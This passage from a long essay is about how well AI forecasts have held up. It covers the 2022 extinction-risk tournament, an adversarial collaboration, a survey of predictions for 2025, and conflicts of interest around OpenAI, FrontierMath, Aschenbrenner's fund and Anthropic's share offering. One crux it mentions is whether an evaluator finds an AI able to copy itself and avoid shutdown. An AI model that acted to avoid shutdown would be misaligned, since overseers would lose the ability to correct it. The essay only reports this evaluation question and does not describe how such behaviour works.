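The reasons given for a revision can also be tested. An honest reviser says what he used to think, names the evidence that changed his mind, and ideally says beforehand what evidence would do so. The group does well on the first two. On the third, one of its forecasters told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that a year of new data should reduce the forecast's uncertainty on average, but could increase it if the date seemed to be moving later. That commitment is modest, but Musk has not made a similar one about his own dates.

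The group's main weakness is that it has changed what it forecasts. Its milestone was first the superhuman coder, then the automated coder, and then the superhuman AI researcher. It has also changed whether its dates allow for a slowdown. It announced each change and had a reason for it, but readers comparing its forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 have to work out how the milestones relate.

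The wagers do not have this problem, because their terms stay the same whatever the forecasters now believe. In April 2025, Lifland thought the group would probably lose its bet with Basch. He presumably still thought so in August 2026, when his median for the easier automated coder was January 2030. By November he expected AI to surpass the bet's milestone in 2027, but Basch still collects $100 if AI has not reached it by the end of 2028.

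## Tournaments, arranged disagreements and graded surveys

The AI Futures Project wrote and graded its own predictions. In a forecasting tournament, an organiser writes the questions, many people answer the same ones, and the organiser scores everyone by the same rule. Each person also states a probability, which gives an onlooker more information than a bet does.

The largest tournament on threats to human survival, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for it. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics over a year or two. The experts studied nuclear war, biological threats, AI and other dangers, and only a minority of them worked on AI.

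### Paying for accuracy about the year 2100

Tournaments reward accuracy with a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The best-known rule, the Brier score, is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. Her expected penalty depends on what she reports:

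| She reports | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability she believes. A pundit who calls the event certain to make better television will score worse on average, and so will one who says 50% to avoid taking a position.

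The rule can be applied only once the outcome is known, but the tournament's main questions ran to 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and near-term events are poor guides to the long-run result. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The idea was that nobody can predict the other group's answers well without understanding its arguments. The institute also gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

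A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it gives the prize to whoever best predicts the crowd's answers, even when the whole crowd is wrong. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They may have been better judges in general, or their own views may have been close to the crowd's, making its answers easier to guess.

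### Four months of argument

Participants made their own forecasts and revised them over four stages. They worked in teams, arguing in online comment threads and writing joint summaries of their reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

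The two groups still disagreed at the end of the tournament. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The institute reported that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although there was money on offer for persuading others.

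The tournament also asked whether world output would, in any year before 2100, exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 15%. Moll and MacAskill bet on a similar question. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%, and the AI experts did not move. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports from the institute's data that the superforecasters finished at 2.75%, so the gap between the two groups grew from fivefold to ninefold.

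That gap is less certain than it looks, because only five AI experts answered the growth question. In a survey just after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered it, and their median was 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters. The same survey asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined by the same 15% growth, and the medians were 15% for the AI experts and 3.8% for the superforecasters. Growth by 2070 can't be more likely than growth by 2100, yet calling it "transformative AI" seems to have tripled the AI experts' median. The survey offered no prizes and people may have rushed it, but the wording mattered about as much as the difference in expertise.

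Other surveys are just as sensitive. Rewording a question about the same level of AI can move the median date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave a chance of extinction about a million times smaller than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among people used to probabilities.

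Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, waiting more than a week for replies, and having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

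### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

If shallow contact was the problem, closer contact should have helped. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design and carry out together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven, the sceptics and the "concerned". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism community had suggested the experts who made up the concerned group.

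Over eight weeks, each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours reading, forecasting and holding discussions, some by video call. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
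|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The best crux for both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

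To measure how much one person would learn from a question, the institute asked for three numbers. In its example, a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25% thinks some event is 20% likely. If it happens she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. As with any honest forecaster's revisions, her two possible future beliefs average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

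The same arithmetic limits how far any crux can be expected to close a gap. Suppose a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that some event is 20% likely. If it happens, they will move to 45% and 5%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0%. The gap between them will be either 40 points or 20, and on average it will be

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24

which is exactly the gap they have now. Unless the two might swap places, they can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

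The two sides mostly agreed about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. Yudkowsky and Christiano also had trouble finding a disagreement to bet on. The institute has kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more.

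### Why they did not converge

In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) called it a scientific puzzle that rational people had exchanged millions of words without converging, even though they were paid to persuade each other.

Poor engagement is a reasonable explanation for the tournament's result but a weak one for the collaboration's, because each side there could summarise the other's arguments well. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the collaboration, and more time might have moved that group further. But the sceptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points, even though their median participant spent 80 hours.

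The shortage of near-term tests is also real, and it explains why events before 2030 are unlikely to settle the matter, but not why the arguments themselves had so little effect. A writer in Asterisk who has argued the sceptical side of the growth debate for years attributes this to weak arguments on both sides. In the writer's view, people should not change their minds much on weak evidence, so they stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. The writer admits that this explanation is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition.

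The numbers fit this account fairly well. To raise her estimate from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Evidence only three times as likely would make a respectable argument in most fields, but it would raise her estimate only to 0.36%.

The collaboration also found starting beliefs of the kind Asterisk describes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous, and more time spent on theoretical arguments would not have given them that evidence.

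The two groups were closer on AI itself than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants saw a 40% chance. The two groups disagreed about speed. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450.

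Social influence may have played a part as well. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence. But in the tournament, the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI drew closer together, with the spread falling by 38%, while their distance from the experts remained. They could evidently be persuaded, at least by one another. (The spread among AI experts grew by 35%, but there were only nine of them.)

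Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had at least run a study together and could argue about its results, but nobody can run a study of the world in 2100.

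### How the near-term questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
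| Best score on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the 57-subject test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. On the Olympiad, the Brier penalty is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

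The four results favor the experts, but they are hardly independent evidence, since all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve. Suppose a reader began with equal trust in both groups. If she treats the four as a single result, with the average ratio between the two columns of about 2.8, her confidence that the experts understood AI progress better rises to 74%. If she instead treats them as independent and multiplies the ratios, what happened was about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures, and her confidence rises to 98%.

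The climate questions are another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

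Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had also been less accurate than simple extrapolation. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule.

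The institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but so far it can't. People with good short-run scores were no more or less worried about extinction than people with bad ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the AI experts, again only five people, gave it 9%.

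The superforecasters' reputation for caution about AI comes from forecasts made in 2022, and their outlook has since changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

### A survey of what 2025 would bring

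Questions that resolve within a year give faster feedback. Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, which scored the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as rather junior, with short timelines. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly above 10%.

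| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
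| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The starting scores include o3, a model that OpenAI announced as the survey was getting under way. The earliest respondents saw lower ones.)

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good, except on Cybench. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because regulators might notice. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems. A few respondents had predicted an average above 1.82 on that test, which is more than its tasks allow. Like Barnett with MATH, they had probably not looked closely at what they were forecasting.

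How well a person forecasts benchmarks says little about the rest of their timeline. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. It says this explains much of the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

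The revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey was partly at fault because it gave a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while the combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. With the right starting figure, those who assumed it would triple would have forecast about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Correcting the starting figure removes less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth, even though they were among the most bullish people in the world about AI.

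The respondents erred in the other direction on public concern, overestimating it by a factor of three. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake in its Gallup forecast. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone by. The questions depended on OpenAI's own framework, and a fourth, about persuasion, never resolved because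 the company dropped that category in April.

### Scorecards of famous predictions

Most public figures don't enter tournaments or fill in surveys, so several websites collect what they have said and grade it afterwards. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had logged 11. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The failures include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

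A success rate of one in five on such a list doesn't show how well people in general forecast AI, because the predictions that get attention are usually bold ones, which usually fail. Suppose people whose probabilities are perfectly accurate make 1,000 predictions, giving 900 of the events a 90% chance and the other 100 a 20% chance. A complete record would show 830 successes. A journalist who recorded only the 100 long shots, because they made headlines, would find 20 successes and conclude that forecasters are hopeless. If a chief executive presents a long shot as something he expects, though, it is fair to count its failure against him.

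The choice of list can reverse the conclusion. All four failures in the Ledger came from expecting too much too soon, whereas the tournament's participants expected too little of AI on every benchmark. The choice of sources also matters for forecasts of growth. In Tom Cunningham's collection, AI insiders expect far more growth than economists do. But the collection draws on documents that argue for a forecast at length, and people who expect nothing unusual are less likely to write one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put the same questions to economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in all five groups was American growth of 2.5% a year. Some people at AI companies surely expect far more, but they don't seem to be typical of their colleagues.

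Hindsight adds a different bias, because whoever compiles the list may already know how each prediction turned out. If they start with well-known embarrassments, the list will contain many failures. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger's entry for this prediction dates from June 2026, long after it was clear that radiologists still had jobs.

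The grader also has to choose a test, because Hinton didn't supply one. The Ledger uses the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This is a fair test of his advice about training, but he also made a claim about accuracy in reading scans, which a headcount doesn't measure. The main figure the site displays is a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% by 2055, so it is using one forecast as evidence against another. To its credit, the Ledger publishes its grading rule, its evidence and every change of verdict.

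Hindsight can also make a grader too lenient. The AI Prophecy Index, a similar site, marks a prediction of $100 billion in AI revenue as "confirmed on a combined basis". It counts the combined cloud-computing revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, more than $270 billion, but much of that pays for ordinary storage and web hosting. Amazon's cloud business alone took in $128.7 billion, so the prediction could hardly have failed this test.

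Even the Ledger's single success is doubtful evidence of foresight. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting the Olympiad gold medal, but he had only put the probability at 16% or more. A forecast of 16% gets a Brier penalty of 0.71, nearly three times the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

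## Disclosure of financial interests, employment limits and stated probabilities

Readers can score a forecast only after its date has passed, but if the forecaster discloses her interests, they can take those into account before then. She can disclose four things.

| What she discloses | What a reader can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake, such as shares, salary or funding | Ask which way the money might push the forecast | Whether it did |
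| Limits on speech, such as a promise not to criticise an employer | Judge whether her silence means agreement | What she would have said |
| Probabilities with dates | Score them later, or offer a bet at suitable odds | Why she holds them |
| Reasoning and data | Look for the mistake | Whether these reasons are the ones that persuaded her |

Many forecasters disclose only one of these three things. For example, a chief executive's shareholding may be public although he has never stated a probability. A researcher may publish her probabilities but be unable to mention the experiment that convinced her.

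### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Kokotajlo did not sign. In a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future. He was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

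In May 2024 Vox published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and the company had never carried it out. Days later, Gizmodo reported, Vox obtained documents containing the threat that were signed by Altman and other executives, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, removed the promise from its standard paperwork and said it would release people who had made it.

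Agreements like this distort what the public hears about a company. Suppose 100 people leave, 40 of them think its plans are dangerous, and 30 of those 40 sign. If everyone who is free to speak does so, the public hears from 60 people who are satisfied and 10 who are worried. The worried then make up 14% of those who speak, compared with 40% of those who left.

Secrecy about the agreement also made it hard to tell who had been released from it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* therefore invited former employees to state publicly that they were free to criticise the company. Nobody still bound by the agreement could honestly say this, so silence was weak evidence that a person was still bound, although some people will have stayed silent because they disliked publicity.

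On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish criticism about risk by withholding vested equity, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for protection for people who disclose confidential information after other routes have failed. Six signed anonymously, all of them current or former OpenAI staff, including every signatory who still worked there.

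Commenters in simeon_c's thread disagreed about ordinary confidentiality agreements. One proposed that people publicly list the ones they have signed, with their rough scope. Another had signed about three and thought most of them were not useful to know about, but agreed that people should disclose any promise to withhold an opinion. That standard seems right, although someone who has promised only to protect technical secrets can still publish a timeline but may have to leave out the best evidence for it.

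Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he cared about being able to speak, but weaker evidence for his forecast. He expected money to lose most of its value to him once advanced AI arrived, so by his own reckoning, giving up the 85% was a smaller sacrifice than it appears. OpenAI let him keep the equity, so he still had a financial interest in the company he criticises. Unless he has since disposed of the equity, readers of his later forecasts should know about that interest.

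### Who paid for FrontierMath

A financial interest can also affect the evidence that forecasters use. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without naming the sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had scored about 25% on it. The same day, a fifth version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the first four versions had not mentioned.

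A month later, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had never heard about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI could also see the solutions, but would get only the questions for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising.

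Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as a funder. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before o3 came out. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, who had conceded the benchmark bet a year earlier, admitted the mistake and wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement".

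OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One reader offered an even-odds bet that OpenAI would refuse to put that agreement in writing. Others worried less about training than about model selection, because a company that holds the answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whatever raises the score. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on unseen problems.

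Forecasters in the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025 started from that score, a FrontierMath figure of 24% that OpenAI had measured itself on problems it owned. Nobody has shown that the figure was wrong, but a forecaster who knew how it was produced might reasonably have allowed for a lower starting point.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The list includes nearly $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI risk. Readers can now see how much Epoch depends on a donor with strong views about AI. But a list of donors would not by itself reveal another arrangement like FrontierMath, because OpenAI was a customer rather than a donor.

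### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak. According to *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026), Aschenbrenner expected AI to reach human level in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030. He then founded a hedge fund with the same name as the essay and invested in companies, such as chipmakers, that would profit if he was right.

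Several of Aschenbrenner's shorter-range forecasts were accurate. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker writer's judgment that he had correctly predicted spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese espionage and the troubles of software firms. His fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July chip shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded cash, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to a rival at a discount.

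On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which leaked. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he disclosed a 65% loss for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. The two figures are consistent, because $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by June and then fallen to about $189 by September. An investment of $100 made in June would have fallen to $35 by September.

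This loss provides almost no evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because borrowing can ruin even an investor who is right about AI. The earlier gains are better evidence in his favor, but they also depended on share prices over two years and on how much he had borrowed.

Aschenbrenner's official filings gave a poor picture of what he believed. American fund managers must report their holdings of listed shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but the filings leave out cash and shares in private companies. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warned that the cut might not be a real retreat. The fund still had a stake in Anthropic, which was private at the time. A reader who saw only the filing might have concluded that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in AI, when he was about to bring his date for superintelligence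 forward by two years.

The letter recommends Anthropic. Aschenbrenner has a financial tie to the company, and his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The press has reported both ties, so readers can allow for them. The investors who received the letter knew that he was describing his own portfolio, but people who read "superintelligence in 2028" in a headline may not know this.

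### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's own shares had started trading five days before the date on that letter. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

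Anthropic's staff have long had a financial interest in its success, but the company's shares now have a public price that reacts to news. An employee with 20,000 shares would have gained about $750,000 on paper in those two weeks, more than three times the largest stake in the bet on explosive growth. If one of her forecasts moved the price by 1%, she would gain or lose more than $20,000.

The public can find out more about the financial interests of company leaders than about those of their staff. Directors and senior executives of listed American companies must publish their holdings and usually report any trade within two business days. An ordinary researcher has no such duty, so readers of her forecast have to rely on her to mention any shares she owns.

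Company leaders can also be penalized for dishonest forecasts, because investors can sue over public statements that mislead them about something important. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. By that standard, an executive who honestly predicts powerful AI by 2027 runs little legal risk if he is simply wrong, but more if his own engineers had told him it was impossible and he didn't disclose this. The same rule gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from naming dates, which would leave the public with less to check.

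Staff opinions also find their way into other people's forecasts. In August Kokotajlo assumed that AI was doubling programmers' speed, which gave an automated coder in May 2028. With the factor of 4 that Anthropic's employees had reported, his formula would have given

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(4 − 1)) ≈ 13 months

or September 2027. The employees may have been sincere, and may even have been right. But most of them presumably own shares in the company whose progress they were rating, and their answer moves the date by eight months.

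### How a holding can be a conflict and a sign of sincerity

As with Musk's holdings, the same shares can be evidence of what a forecaster believes and give her a reason to exaggerate. They are weaker evidence the more likely people without the belief are to own them too. Suppose an AI company pays everyone partly in shares, and 95% of staff who expect transformation own some, as do 80% of those who don't. Learning that an employee owns shares should raise a reader's confidence in her sincerity only from 50% to 54%. If instead 20% of believers would borrow heavily to buy AI shares and only 2% of other people would, learning that she had done so should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 91%.

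The employee therefore has the full conflict of interest and almost no evidence of sincerity to offset it. Aschenbrenner's borrowing was much stronger evidence of belief. But hedge fund managers typically keep about a fifth of the gains and don't refund losses, so a manager may take risks with other people's money that he would not take with his own.

When a forecaster can sell her shares matters at least as much as how much she owns. If she can sell tomorrow, she profits when people believe her forecast, whether or not it comes true. If she has to hold the shares until the forecast date, she profits mainly when the company has done well, which puts her closer to the position of someone who has made a bet. A forecaster who discloses only "I own shares in Anthropic" leaves out the most useful details, which are when she got the shares, when she may sell them and whether she has been selling.

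A financial holding can bias a forecast even when it proves that the forecaster is sincere. People find it easier to believe what would make them rich, and a test of honesty will not detect this bias in someone who believes her own forecast.

### Whether warnings are marketing

Some critics go further and say that company leaders' forecasts are advertising. Forecasts that AI will be powerful could work this way, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, and engineers will want to join it.

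In May 2023 Altman and more than 300 others signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, Fortune (2023) reported. Critics argue that such warnings serve AI companies' financial interests, because they make the product seem extraordinarily powerful and frighten governments into writing rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules of this kind.

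One reply is that such warnings can hurt a company by giving regulators, hostile lawyers and nervous customers a quotation to use against it. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people, which suggests that most firms don't think a deadly reputation helps sales. Altman also wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

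The other reply is that people with much less to sell say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he endorsed *A Right to Warn* along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both academics. This supports taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't support every probability that a chief executive gives. The superforecasters in the 2022 extinction tournament had no stake in AI either, and they gave far lower estimates of the risk than the AI experts did.

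I find the charge of promotion more convincing for forecasts of dates than for warnings of danger. Promotion could explain part of the gap between company leaders' dates and those of most researchers, but so could inside knowledge, or that people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to start AI companies. There is some evidence against the idea that owning shares leads people to make extreme forecasts. In the Chicago Fed's working paper, the median employee of an AI company expected no more growth than the median economist.

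Sceptics have interests as well. When LeCun made his accusation, his employer, Meta, was giving away its models, and strict rules would have made that harder. He has since founded a company that pursues a different approach to AI and stands to gain if language models reach their limits. Gary Marcus writes books and a newsletter for readers who want to hear that the industry is overconfident, and each bet he offers brings him publicity. Short sellers of AI shares profit from pessimistic forecasts. These interests don't show that the sceptics are wrong, but a reader who asks about Amodei's shares should also ask what the sceptics stand to gain.

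### What Alexander's probabilities settled

Scott Alexander published *My AI Opinions* in June 2026 because someone had misinterpreted his views and he wanted one page he could refer people to. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He considers 2031 the most likely year. For each estimate, he lists the arguments that would move it up or down.

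The page makes his view of *AI 2027* clear, so nobody can now fairly cite its date as his median forecast. He also shows that he had not quietly backed away from an earlier view. He points to statements from the time of publication, including one that gave only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in the story.

Alexander also discloses where his numbers come from. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and leans towards Lifland's later dates, partly because he can't follow every step of Kokotajlo's argument. Readers can therefore see that his forecast and Lifland's are only partly independent evidence for the early 2030s.

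But one reader took Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 as a 25% chance that office employment would collapse by then, and challenged him to bet on it. Others replied that he had separately estimated how long employers would take to adopt the technology. Readers also disagreed about whether an existing model already met his definition of AGI. He names no test or judge, so at the end of 2027 he and his critics may be unable to agree on whether AGI has arrived.

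His best-known number has a similar problem. Alexander puts the chance of doom at 20%, by which he means that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity will want to do so. If they don't, he sees a further 30% chance that AI, or something that goes wrong on the way to it, permanently curtails humanity's potential. The chance of either outcome is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Many people use "doom" for both, so one journalist could report 20% and another 44% from the same page. Alexander also says his estimate would be a few points above or below 20%, depending on whether he allows for a pause in AI development. He rounds because people get annoyed by figures like 18%, and says he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. The dates assume no international pause, although he thinks a well-designed one has a 40% chance of happening before it is too late.

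Disclosure of reasoning is also limited because only companies know some of the relevant facts. Alexander's arguments depend on how quickly AI's time horizon grows and on whether a shortage of computing power will slow it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to relate time horizon to computing power across 62 AI systems, but only seven had public figures for both. Developers had not revealed the computing power used to train 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. Without these figures, even a fully candid forecaster has to guess how computing power and time horizon are related.

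### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the common assumption that a reader who knows about a conflict of interest will correct for it. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could look more closely, advised them.

Advisers in one group earned more when the estimates were accurate, and advisers in the other two earned more when the estimates were high. In one of those two groups, the estimators knew about this incentive. The table gives rough averages.

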